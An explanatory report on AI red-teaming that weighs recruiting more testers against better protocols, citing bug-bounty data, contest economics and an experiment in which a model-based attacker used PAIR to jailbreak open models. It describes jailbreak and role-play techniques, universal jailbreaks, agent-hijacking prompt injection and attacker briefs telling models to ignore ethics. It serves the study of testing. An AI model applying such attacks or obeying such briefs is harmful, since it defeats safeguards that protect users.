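# Recruiting More Red-Teamers or Designing Better Red-Teaming Protocols

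## What more testers and better protocols each mean

Red-teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The name comes from military war games, where a "red team" played the enemy. Security specialists adopted it for staged break-ins to computer networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, testers of a language model learn what it must not do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy, to bring that behaviour out. Participants at a workshop CSET held in December 2024 acknowledged that the practice had no settled best methods.

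Suppose a developer has ten outside testers working on a new model and some money left. It can hire ten more and give them the same brief, software and fee. Or it can keep the same ten and change the protocol, for example by rewriting the instructions, building a tool that reruns a prompt fifty times and logs the answers, or paying by the finding instead of by the hour. In this report, a tester is a person or team that attacks the system, and a program that does so is an automated attacker. The protocol is everything the organiser sets for the test: instructions, access, tools, time, scoring, pay and the handling of reports.

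In practice, adding testers and improving the protocol overlap. If the first ten testers are all security engineers and the next ten include two virologists, the developer gains new expertise as well as extra hours, and will struggle to tell which produced the new findings. More testers also send in more reports that someone has to read.

Six US companies will soon face a version of this choice. Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Auditors don't have to be red teams, but any who test models will have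 to decide how many testers to use and what those testers should do.

### Who attacks a model, and with what

Large developers keep red teams on staff. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) finds staff most useful early on, when they can decide what outsiders should test, or when legal and intellectual-property concerns keep outsiders away. Contracted experts bring knowledge that the staff lack. OpenAI prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, but it was more concerned with misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3, so it wanted different experts. Academic groups and specialist firms also do red-teaming. Crowdworkers, who take on small paid tasks online, usually have no specialist training.

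Contests are open to anyone who wants to take part. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of valid flaws, though some run only for a limited time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) ran for two months and promised $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that, in a clean chat, would get the model to answer five biosafety questions without setting off moderation. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and OpenAI wanted a universal jailbreak, which works across many different harmful requests.

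What testers can find depends heavily on their access to the model. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels. Testing a model with no safety measures reveals its raw capabilities, but the model is awkward to use, and findings may be out of date by release. Versions with some or all of the measures in place are closer to the product. The released product is the most faithful target, but by then the public already has it. The interface also matters, since direct programmatic access lets a tester send prompts in bulk, while the consumer app shows what an ordinary user would encounter.

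Some of this work is better described as elicitation, which means drawing a behaviour or capability out of a model. A chemist who gets the best possible answer from an unprotected model is eliciting a capability without defeating any safeguard. CSET notes that people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably, which makes it harder to tell what a given exercise measured.

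At the end of an exercise, OpenAI typically asks testers for the prompts and responses, the category of harm, a risk rating and notes on how they arrived at the rating. Other organisers ask for much more or much less, and their instructions vary just as widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words.

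### Attempts, reports and flaws

An attempt is one test of the system, such as a prompt or a conversation. A report is a document that a tester submits. A flaw is a distinct weakness in the system. One tester might make 400 attempts, submit three reports and reveal one flaw, so an organiser who confuses these counts will badly misjudge what the money bought.

At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), some of whom sat on the judging panel, report that the panel sent most submissions back at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that the report gave one example of a known kind of failure without showing a systematic flaw. One security engineer began by submitting single prompts, each of which had drawn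 a harmful answer. The panel objected that such prompts might point to a wider problem or might just have worked by chance. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to demonstrate a pattern of failures, and the reports that did so succeeded.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) draws a similar distinction between issues, examples of an issue, and attacks that elicit an example. Illicit advice would be an issue, instructions for stealing a car would be an example, and each wording that elicits those instructions would be an attack. Because many attacks can elicit the same example, counting attacks gives the largest total.

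The usual statistic counts something close to attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge, human or automated, counts as having produced the unwanted behaviour. That is the definition, anyway. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that many studies really compute the share of harmful *requests* that succeed at least once over many tries, which is a far easier bar. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

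$$1-(1-0.01)^{392}\approx 0.98.$$

They also gave Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests with no jailbreak attached, sampling 50 answers to each at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier evaluation that took one answer per request had reported 31% for the same model, though with a different judge. The additional samples came from repeating the same requests, not from discovering new weaknesses.

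Triage is checking, sorting and ranking reports as they come in. Testers want short forms and developers want detail, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, found that forms across 12 reporting systems ranged from 7 to 53 fields. A duplicate is a report of a flaw that somebody has already reported, whether or not the finders were independent. Rediscovery is when two or more parties find the same flaw without learning of it from each other. Someone who submits a jailbreak copied from social media creates a duplicate if the developer already has it, but has not rediscovered the flaw. A criminal who independently finds a known flaw and doesn't report it has rediscovered it without creating a duplicate.

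Detection probability is the chance that one tester, working under a given protocol, finds a given flaw. Spending the budget on hiring adds testers who each have roughly the same chance as before. Spending it on a better protocol aims to raise that chance, and for some flaws nothing else helps. For example, OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4o, in speech mode, would sometimes imitate the user's voice. Testers with access only to text could not hear this, however many were hired.

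Saturation is the point at which further testing under the same protocol yields almost nothing new. Weeks without new findings are evidence that the protocol has little left to uncover, but they aren't enough to conclude that the model is sound, because testing under a different protocol might still reveal problems.

### What the test is for

Whether the developer should hire more testers or redesign the protocol depends partly on what it wants to know. People run red-teaming exercises for at least four purposes.

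Red-teaming often aims to find new flaws. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a kind of "existence proof" because one convincing example is enough, however common the flaw is. New testers with unusual ideas are an obvious investment for this purpose, and the speech example suggests that new access is too.

A developer may instead want someone competent to examine each kind of harm on its list, such as weapons, medical advice, bias and elections. Adding testers helps only if they cover areas the existing testers have not. Twenty generalists who choose their own topics may all try to get bomb recipes. Assigning areas, which is a change of protocol, could improve coverage more than doubling the number of testers, unless some areas need expertise that none of the current testers has.

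Estimating how often a failure occurs requires a defined set of requests, a fixed number of tries at each, and a judge whose errors have been measured. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail exactly half the time and an automated judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. Adding ten inventive testers who each pick their own prompts would not correct this. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) includes among its eight lessons that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking. A developer that wants to measure a failure rate should probably spend on the protocol first.

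The hardest goal is to support a claim that a system is safe. CSET says that red-teaming can show that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and that its results are a snapshot under particular conditions. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warn that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Still, a search that finds no flaws can be some evidence of safety, to the extent that the testers would have found a flaw had there been one. A developer would therefore need enough testers, a protocol that gives them a real chance of finding flaws, and some evidence that it does, perhaps from planting known flaws and seeing who finds them. Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent experts also reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, a benefit that has little to do with the number of testers.

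### Borrowing from software

Much of the evidence on this choice comes from software security, where outsiders have a long record of reporting flaws. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon has taken vulnerability reports since 1988. Bounty programmes for AI models are young, and their results are hard to see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that sweeping non-disclosure agreements bind participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

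In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of cybersecurity red-teaming, since most AI products are models wrapped in ordinary software and attackers target whichever part is weakest. They acknowledge an opposing view that the two kinds of system differ so much that AI needs its own bounties and rules. For the budget question, the relevant similarity is fairly abstract. In both fields, several people search one target for separate weaknesses, and each person has some chance of finding each weakness. Lessons about how such searches overlap could therefore apply to AI even if the weaknesses are completely different. But the comparison is imperfect in three ways.

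Model outputs are random, so a model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply on the tenth, unlike a typical software bug, which appears whenever someone repeats the right steps. CSET (2024) reports that DEF CON entrants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. In its public Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI (2026) requires attacks that hijack a user's AI agent with planted text to work at least 50% of the time. An attack that works 40% of the time would not count, so the number of flaws recorded depends partly on the threshold the organiser sets.

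It is also harder to tell whether two testers have found the same flaw in a model than in ordinary software. Engineers can often trace two crashes to the same faulty line of code, but a model has no such line. In work on vulnerability disclosure, CSET observes that flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to precisely identify because the models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic. Say one tester gets a forbidden recipe by having the model play a grandmother, and another gets it by having the model play a pirate. If the organiser counts these as one flaw, a third tester looks like a waste of money, but if they count as two, every new tester seems to find something new. Any figure for how often AI testers overlap depends on this kind of decision. Even what counts as harm can be unclear. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics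 against OpenAI's policy and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable.

Finally, a fix may not remove the cause of a successful attack. Programmers can often close a software hole with a small change to the code. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an image classifier, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress on a cure. Software has lasting problems too, such as the Spectre family of processor flaws. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right, a growing crowd of testers could keep submitting variations on a weakness that the developer already knows about and cannot remove, and the number of successful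 attacks would be a poor measure of how much anyone was still learning.

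## The case for recruiting more testers

The best-known argument for using more testers comes from open-source software, which anyone may read and change. Raymond (1997), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, tried to explain why Linux, an operating system that part-time volunteers built over the internet, worked so well. Most companies at the time released software rarely and had a small team look for bugs between releases. Linus Torvalds, who led Linux, released new versions early and often, occasionally more than once a day, and relied on users to find the bugs. Raymond summarized this as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," which became a slogan.

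Raymond used "shallow" to mean easy for somebody. A bug that baffles one person may be obvious to another who uses the program differently or knows different tools. Adding people makes it more likely that someone has the right background for the hardest bug. Raymond also thought extra testers were easy to manage, because they report to a coordinator and don't have to talk to each other. He had seen little duplicated work in Linux, partly because frequent releases delivered each fix before many more people ran into the same bug. A red-teaming exercise on a fixed version of a model lacks that safeguard, because every flaw stays in place until the exercise ends and any tester can find it again.

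Raymond's main evidence was that Linux had not collapsed under undiscovered bugs, which is a single success with nothing to compare it to. Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* objects that most users never look at the code. People can stumble on important security bugs just by using a program, but finding the worst ones requires knowing how it works inside. If so, what matters is how many people can look in the right place, and that depends on access as well as recruitment. Most outside red-teamers see a model only through a chat window or a programming interface, so they resemble Linux users who never opened the source code.

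### Why a second tester finds what the first one missed

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, supply something Raymond did not, which is a mathematical account of why one team's testing runs into diminishing returns. Suppose a bug causes a failure in a fraction $E$ of all tests. The chance that it survives $t$ random tests is then about

$$e^{-Et}.$$

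A large program has many bugs with very different values of $E$. Testing quickly removes the bugs that often cause failures and leaves those that rarely do. Brady and colleagues added up the effects of the remaining bugs and found that the failure rate of the whole program after $t$ tests is roughly $k/t$, where $k$ is a constant for that program and that kind of testing. The bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems had already shown this pattern. A team must therefore double the total number of tests it has run each time it wants to halve the failure rate.

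The argument so far assumes random tests, but real testers concentrate on the uses they expect and the areas they know. Bugs outside that focus survive, however long the testing continues. The authors had seen this in their own software development. A debugging team would improve a program rapidly and then stall, but someone else given the "tested" program often found important bugs quickly.

Suppose a bug affects one in 100,000 of the tests that Ann tends to run, and one in 1,000 of those that Ben tends to run. After 1,000 tests each, Ann has about a 1% chance of finding it, and Ben has a 63% chance. Ann would need around 100,000 tests to match him. Hiring Ben would therefore improve the chance of finding this bug far more than extending Ann's contract would.

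Brady and colleagues recommended that different teams test in parallel rather than in sequence, because each team would then find bugs more often. The teams would presumably find some of the same bugs, a drawback that the recommendation leaves out.

This theory alone doesn't justify recruiting more testers. Ben helps because he runs different tests, so an organiser who told Ann to run Ben's kind of test might do just as well without him. The case for recruitment therefore also needs the premise that people can't easily change how they search. Brady and colleagues didn't argue for this premise, which comes from researchers who applied their theory to bug bounties.

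### Thirty-five bounty programmes

In *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) tried to test the idea behind Raymond's slogan. They collected the dates and amounts of rewards up to February 2016 from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations. Another 45 public programmes did not disclose enough detail about rewards. On their reading of the earlier theory, each security researcher has a unique combination of skills and mindset, which exposes different bugs much as a slight change in the software's environment would. Since people cannot easily change their skills or mindset, each researcher soon runs out of bugs they are suited to find.

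Most of the results are power laws, in which doubling one quantity multiplies another by 2 raised to the exponent.

| What doubles | What changes | Exponent | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in a programme | Bounties paid | 1.10 | 2.14 |
| Time since launch | Bounties per week | −0.40 | 0.76 |
| Bounties paid by a programme | Total money paid | 1.27 | 2.41 |
| One researcher's finds in one programme | That researcher's expected payoff | −0.45 | 0.73 |
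| One researcher's finds across all programmes | That researcher's expected payoff | 0.19 | 1.14 |

The first row is the main evidence for recruiting more testers. A programme with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many bounties, or about 7% more per researcher. The absence of a decline matters more than the 7%, because bounties per researcher should have fallen as programmes grew if researchers in large programmes mostly duplicated each other's work.

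Individual researchers, however, soon reached a limit. The share who had earned more than a given number of bounties in a programme fell to about a third each time that number doubled (an exponent of −1.63). The distribution stopped at a maximum of about 40 bounties according to the paper's text, but about 400 according to a graph caption, so one of these figures is presumably a misprint. Either way, Maillart and colleagues conclude that no single researcher can find most of the bugs in a programme.

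Discoveries also slowed with time. A typical programme had a burst of finds in its first weeks. The rate fell as a power law with an exponent of −0.40, which implies about 40% of the first week's rate by the tenth week and about 16% by the hundredth. (A label on the graph gives −0.34, a slightly gentler decline.) But Twitter's bounties came in at an almost constant rate, and the Russian social network VKontakte had its busiest period months after launch. The average decline could mean that bugs were running out or that researchers were leaving, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

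Maillart and colleagues think that leaving a programme was often the rational choice. They estimated that a researcher's chance of reaching a given number of finds in one programme fell with an exponent of −1.85, while the cumulative reward rose with an exponent of 1.40. The expected payoff, which is the product of the two, therefore fell with an exponent of −0.45, because the rewards didn't grow fast enough to make up for the shrinking chance of getting them. Across all programmes combined, the expected payoff rose slightly, so researchers could gain by moving between them. These estimates are based on how many researchers reached each total, with no record of the hours they worked, so they can't distinguish someone who got bored after three finds from someone who searched for another month and found nothing.

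New programmes seemed to draw people away from existing ones. In a regression on 1,212 monthly observations, each additional programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. Older programmes lost less than young ones, although the authors had expected them to lose the most. An AI developer that opens a bounty will probably face similar competition, and some of the testers it gains will be drawn away from other developers.

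The resulting advice is to spend on recruiting newcomers to a programme rather than on retaining people who have already done well in it. Maillart and colleagues criticise Uber on these grounds for designing its 2016 bounty partly to identify and hire the best researchers. They think researchers complement each other, whereas Uber's approach would make sense if one good researcher could stand in for another. They add that people with no hope of a job might stop taking part. They also suggest drawing attention to major software updates, which give everybody something new to examine, so even these advocates of large crowds want some changes to the protocol.

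### What the exponent can support

This evidence is observational, since nobody assigned extra researchers to some programmes and not to others. A famous company with a large website attracts more researchers and also has more bugs to find. The number of bounties would then rise with the number of researchers even if the last few hundred found only bugs that the others would have found a week later.

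A less obvious problem is that the count of researchers seems to leave out people who searched but earned nothing. Maillart and colleagues describe researchers as "enrolled" in a programme, but the data they describe are records of rewards. This omission would make the relation between researchers and bounties partly mechanical, because everyone counted has earned at least one bounty by definition.

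Suppose 1,000 people search each of two websites equally hard. One site has 50 bugs to find and the other has 500, and each bug goes to a searcher at random. The first site will pay about 49 different people and the second about 394. An analyst who sees only the payments will record eight times as many researchers and ten times as many bounties at the second site, which gives an exponent of 1.10. This matches the published figure by chance, since other numbers would give other exponents, but in this set-up the exponent is always above 1. Both sites had the same number of people searching, so the published exponent is compatible with recruitment having no effect at all, as well as with it working as claimed.

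The number of bounties paid is a poor measure of severity, because a trivial bug counts as much as one that exposes every customer's password. Later finds earned more on average, perhaps because they were more serious or because programmes had to raise payments to keep testers interested.

The third row of the table also complicates a developer's decision about where to spend its next dollar. A programme that paid twice as many bounties spent about 2.4 times as much on them, or roughly 20% more per bounty. That excludes the cost of staff to read the reports that earned nothing.

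In these programmes, many different people found bugs worth paying for, and hardly anyone found a large share of them. That fits the idea that testers differ in what they can find, and it gives a developer some reason to expect a new tester to be useful. But it doesn't measure how useful the next one would be.

### The few who find the most

An organiser who accepts that testers differ might still decide to recruit better testers instead of more of them. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* takes this position, though Trail of Bits is a security consultancy that sells code audits and would gain if companies took its advice. *On Bounties and Boffins* draws on *Fixing a Hole*, a book chapter by Ryan Ellis, Keman Huang and colleagues that analysed 61 HackerOne programmes over 23 months and Facebook's own bounty over 45 months. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver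 Bullet for Better Security*, the chapter's message was that an elite few produce the most reports and the best ones, and that many organisations may do better to hire testers directly.

Across the two datasets, the 7% of participants who had sold ten or more bugs earned 1,622 bounties. The six most productive people on HackerOne together earned 161 bounties, and the seven most productive at Facebook earned 274. Trail of Bits adds that this group reports the most critical bugs and that its members work on more than one target. The top 1% on HackerOne had each submitted bugs to nearly five programmes on average. HackerOne advertised more than 300,000 registered hackers at the time, but many were inactive or had never found a bug. Trail of Bits asks why a company wouldn't simply hire the best hackers as consultants.

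These figures also make it very likely that the misprinted maximum for a single programme should be 40, not 400. The top six averaged 27 bounties each across all the HackerOne programmes, and the top seven at Facebook averaged 39, so a maximum of about 40 fits well. A maximum of 400 would be more than twice what the top six earned together.

The objection is weaker than it first sounds, because the other 93% of participants earned 2,523 bounties, or 61% of the total. Those numbers don't support Trail of Bits' claim that "Only an elite few are getting the work done". A company that had invited only the top 7% might have missed more than half of the bugs. The top 7% would have found some of these bugs if less prolific researchers hadn't reported them first, and others may have been too minor to matter. The bounty counts don't show how many bugs fall into each group, but they do show that many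 people who each found one or two bugs together found a substantial number.

Trail of Bits's argument about cost is stronger. Staff had to handle every bug submitted to the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub, but only 4–5% qualified for payment. A small invited group should send fewer submissions that don't qualify. An AI developer could save even more, because its reviewers may have to rerun a conversation many times to see whether a failure is repeatable.

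The usual reply is that nobody knows beforehand who will find the rare flaw. If a developer could identify that person, it would hire only that tester. Even afterwards, the data behind *Fixing a Hole* weren't enough to establish what distinguished the top performers. *Fixing a Hole* suggests that they might have improved with practice, had more raw talent, or been professionals among hobbyists. Trail of Bits suspected that some were whole teams sharing an account, or specialists who waited for new programmes and collected one kind of bug.

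This reply is weaker than its supporters would like, because a tester's record of good finds in five programmes is evidence of how they will do in the sixth. Past success may help a developer predict who will find many flaws, but it is of very little help in predicting who will find the one that everybody else misses. A developer would then want some proven testers and some unproven ones from unusual backgrounds, in proportions that depend on whether it is more worried about common flaws or rare ones.

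### Whether a bigger field puts people off

Adding testers may change how hard the existing ones work. Economists have studied this in contests, where each new entrant reduces everyone else's chance of winning and so the reward for effort. In some of their models, the ideal number of contestants is two. The opposing argument is that each entrant is another independent try, and a sponsor who needs only one excellent answer benefits from more tries even if the average answer gets worse.

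*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects at TopCoder, a company that ran programming contests. Entrants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and a computer scored their programs. TopCoder divided them into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed against each other for rank and sometimes cash. The rooms worked on the same problems but varied in size, largely because entrants don't arrive in multiples of 20 and some who sign up never appear. The number of rivals therefore varied almost at random. Boudreau and colleagues compared 9,661 combinations of room and problem, covering 645 problems from 2001 to 2007, and adjusted for the entrants' skill in each room.

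Each additional rival lowered the average score by about five points, from a typical average of 283. Going from 15 people to 20 would lower the average by about 25 points, or 9%. The study attributes this to reduced effort, inferred from the scores. The best score in the room fell less than the average, and on some problems it rose as more people competed.

Extra rivals mostly discouraged effort on problems that drew on a single field of knowledge, but they improved the best result on problems that combined several fields. TopCoder labelled each problem by the fields it drew on, and the study treated multi-field problems as more uncertain because they had no standard method of solution. One single-field problem was to calculate how far a stack of playing cards could reach over the edge of a table. It needed a well-known mathematical series, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem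 about basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it produced a working solution.

The study also offers some evidence that winners are hard to predict. The chance that the top-rated person in a room won fell by 7% with each additional field of knowledge, although that estimate was not statistically significant. Boudreau and colleagues cite other research on InnoCentive, a website for scientific problems, which found that people were more likely to solve a problem the further it was from their own field. This is a good reason to include outsiders, but it does little to justify adding more people who resemble the first ten.

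Applied to red-teaming, these results suggest hiring more testers when nobody knows what kind of failure to look for, and fewer when the task is to check for familiar ones. Checking whether a model is still vulnerable to last year's jailbreaks is more like the playing cards, while looking for failures in a new ability, such as controlling a computer, is more like the basketball. This is an inference from programming contests. A large group is more attractive in red-teaming, because an AI developer can use every distinct flaw its testers find, whereas TopCoder needed only one winning program per problem. But 99% of the rooms held between 15 and 20 people, so the study doesn't show what happens when a group grows from 10 to 200.

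The loss of effort may not carry over either, since testers paid by the hour aren't competing for a prize. Bounty hunters do have some reason to give up on crowded targets, because a rival may report the same flaw first. But even in a pure contest, extra entrants can increase effort. Korpeoglu (2015) argues that earlier theory overlooked how they make the runner-up stronger, which forces anyone who wants to win to work harder. On that analysis, opening a contest to everyone is the best policy more often than economists had thought.

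### The argument as AI companies make it

Microsoft recently made a case for outside testers that resembles Raymond's. In July, Siva Kumar (2026) announced the company's External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. He argues that many of the most dangerous failures can only be found with specialist knowledge, fluency in several languages or familiarity with a region, and that no single internal team can have all of these. A team in Washington State may never notice that a model gives dangerous advice in Tamil, or that a phrase the team considers harmless incites violence somewhere else. Adding ten more English speakers would not provide this wider coverage, so the argument supports recruiting testers with different languages and backgrounds.

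EXTRA has two parts, and only the first amounts to hiring testers. Microsoft is building a network of specialists who can join its red team for work on particular languages, kinds of attack or technical subjects. It has also given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents. The University of Washington and New York University each received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026) and NYU (2026). These gifts are unrestricted, so the laboratories don't have to attack a Microsoft model or submit reports. Microsoft hopes that the alliance will also produce better testing methods, which would make it as much an investment in protocols as in people. In the announcement, Microsoft explains why it expects outsiders to help but doesn't give the number of flaws that outsiders found and its internal team had missed.

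HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, makes a broader case for using many testers, though she has a commercial interest because her company makes money by connecting organisations with independent researchers. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) reports her view that the benefit of many eyes always came from the different perspectives behind them. She doubts that adding more AI models provides the same variety, because developers train them on similar data. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026), she writes that running one model a hundred times produces "variations of one kind" and that an industry relying on a handful of models shares their blind spots. She argues that thousands of independent researchers start from places that no model does.

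Sprague's evidence is mostly about money. Researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne's bounty platform in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier, and valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 222% while the number of programmes covering AI systems doubled over two years. Customers evidently still think researchers are worth paying. But payouts would also rise if more companies opened programmes or if prices went up, even if the value an extra researcher adds to each programme stayed the same. Sprague herself says that routine findings now earn less and that the gains are going to people who do what the models can't.

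HackerOne's practice has moved some way towards the view that a few people matter most. So many people now submit plausible reports written with AI that the company began prioritising researchers with a record of valid, original findings in its triage in 2026. Everyone else waits longer. Sprague defends this as long as talented newcomers can climb quickly, but it still disadvantages the people whom Maillart and colleagues wanted programmes to recruit.

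Her point about shared blind spots may apply to human crowds as well. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 85% of the researchers who responded said they were building their AI skills. If a thousand researchers all used the same few models on the same target, their searches might be much more alike than those of Brady's software testers in the 1990s. A developer recruiting today would want to know which tools applicants use, as well as how many applicants there are.

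## The case for better protocols

Advocates of better protocols note that testers mostly look where the organiser tells them to. If the brief is to get a chatbot to produce insults, a hundred testers will collect many insults, and perhaps none will check whether the chatbot leaks other customers' bank details. Another hundred testers with the same brief would mostly collect more insults. To find the leak, the organiser has to change the brief or rely on a tester to go beyond it.

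In 2024, Feffer and Sinha argued that the field had no agreed way to design such a brief. They compared six published exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and a public event at DEF CON. Some organisers ran a single round, while others used the first round to decide what to test in the second. One exercise concentrated on national security, but looking for anything "harmful" was more common. Organisers published examples of the harmful outputs from only three of the exercises.

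Organisers often kept the goal broad because they hoped testers would cover many kinds of harm, but in an early Anthropic exercise, some crowdworkers with little time kept returning to one kind because it was easy to produce. Crowds generally chose easy areas, and Feffer and Sinha warn that harder ones may have gone completely untested. Subject experts usually had more time, and sometimes a version of the model without its safeguards. They chose different risks and examined them in more detail.

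A second group of crowdworkers with the same short deadline would presumably attack the same easy areas, which weakens the case for spending the money on recruitment. But the experts also knew more than the crowdworkers, so these case studies can't show how much of the difference came from the protocol.

Feffer and Sinha's remedy was a list of questions for organisers. Before an exercise, organisers should decide which version of the model they are testing, what threat they have in mind and what would count as success. Other questions cover the testers' time, computing power, instructions, access and tools, and who will be responsible for fixing the flaws they find. The list is sensible, but it doesn't show which answers help testers find more flaws.

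### Changing only the instructions

Two years later, Feffer and colleagues ran an experiment on one item from that list, the instructions. Psychologists have known for decades about the framing effect, in which people may respond differently to the same problem when its wording changes. Feffer and colleagues suspected that the wording of red-teaming briefs had a similar effect.

In a review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 with automated attackers, instructions differed along thirteen dimensions: how narrowly they named a subject, how long they were, whether they gave examples, whether they defined harm, what expertise they required, which system and interface were under attack, what they forbade, whether testers also judged the answers, how organisers scored success, what format reports took, what limits applied to time and queries, whether everyone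 worked at once, and what incentives were offered. Instructions for people often set limits, such as not deleting data, while those for automated attackers commonly told them to ignore law and ethics.

The experiment used five real briefs written for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each brief for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets of instructions. For example, the target was physical harm at the vaguest level and loss of life at the next, and the most specific level added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.

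The study used a small language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, instead of human testers. The model read each set of instructions and wrote 100 attack prompts. It then improved them with PAIR, a standard procedure in which the attacker repeatedly rewrites a prompt after seeing how the target responded. The targets were five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This produced 22,500 attacks, but the targets sometimes failed to return a valid response, which left 20,812 usable attacks. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

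| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Specificity | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |

All four features were statistically significant. Instructions with worked examples succeeded about half as often again as those without. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition draws attention to a boundary and may trigger a refusal. They also suggest that short instructions leave an attacker free to use what it already knows and long ones supply useful context, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. (After adjustment for the other features, short instructions did better than long ones.)

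The experimenters controlled only the kind of harm and the level of detail. The other features came with the five original briefs. Anthropic's and the AI Security Institute's briefs had examples, while Meta's and the AI Security Institute's had definitions. Comparing briefs on either feature therefore sets two against three, and any other difference between the two groups could explain the result.

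The result for length has a similar problem. One medium-length set came from Gray Swan's brief, which was for security professionals breaking into computer systems. The rewritten version told testers to look for exposed intellectual property but not to steal or copy it. The resulting attack was a request for the model to check a leaked code repository for security risks, which is barely harmful. Shortening that brief would probably not have made it a good one.

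### How much the instructions matter

To compare the instructions with other influences, Feffer and colleagues used odds, which are the chance that an attack succeeds divided by the chance that it fails. A typical change of target model, meaning one standard deviation, multiplied the odds by 1.31. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by 1.24, and a typical change of template (the original brief) by 1.16. Starting from the overall success rate of about 17%, these changes would raise it to about 21%, 20% and 19%, respectively.

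The template figure of 1.16 understates how much the choice of brief matters, because it covers only the differences that remain, such as tone and rules of engagement, after the statistical analysis accounts for examples and definitions. Versions of the same brief don't differ in whether they include examples or definitions, so choosing a brief also means choosing those two features.

From these figures, Feffer and colleagues concluded that instructions mattered nearly as much as the choice of target. That is true of the five open-weight models, which were fairly easy to attack. When they added an unnamed frontier model with much stronger defences, the multiplier for a typical change of target rose from 1.31 to about 5.7. Good instructions evidently don't make a well-defended model as easy to attack as a weakly defended one.

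Using a frontier model also changed which features of the instructions seemed to matter. Length was the strongest predictor of success against the open models, but it had no significant effect on attacks against the frontier model alone. In another run, where a frontier model wrote the instructions and attacks, length and specificity still mattered, but the effects of examples and definitions remained significant only if the analysis ignored the remaining differences between templates. Those differences had become larger, with a multiplier of about 1.6. A developer can reasonably conclude that the choice of brief matters, but has less reason to be confident about which of its sentences affect success.

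People may also react differently from simulated testers. A definition of harm that makes an AI attacker refuse to cooperate could help a person recognise a subtle failure. All the success rates also depend on one judge, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that another judge might have produced completely different numbers. They didn't vary the number of attackers, so the experiment can't show whether a better brief helps more than adding testers.

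A higher success rate does not necessarily mean that an attacker has found more flaws, because it could score very well by copying one worked example a hundred times and changing only the details, which would expose a single weakness.

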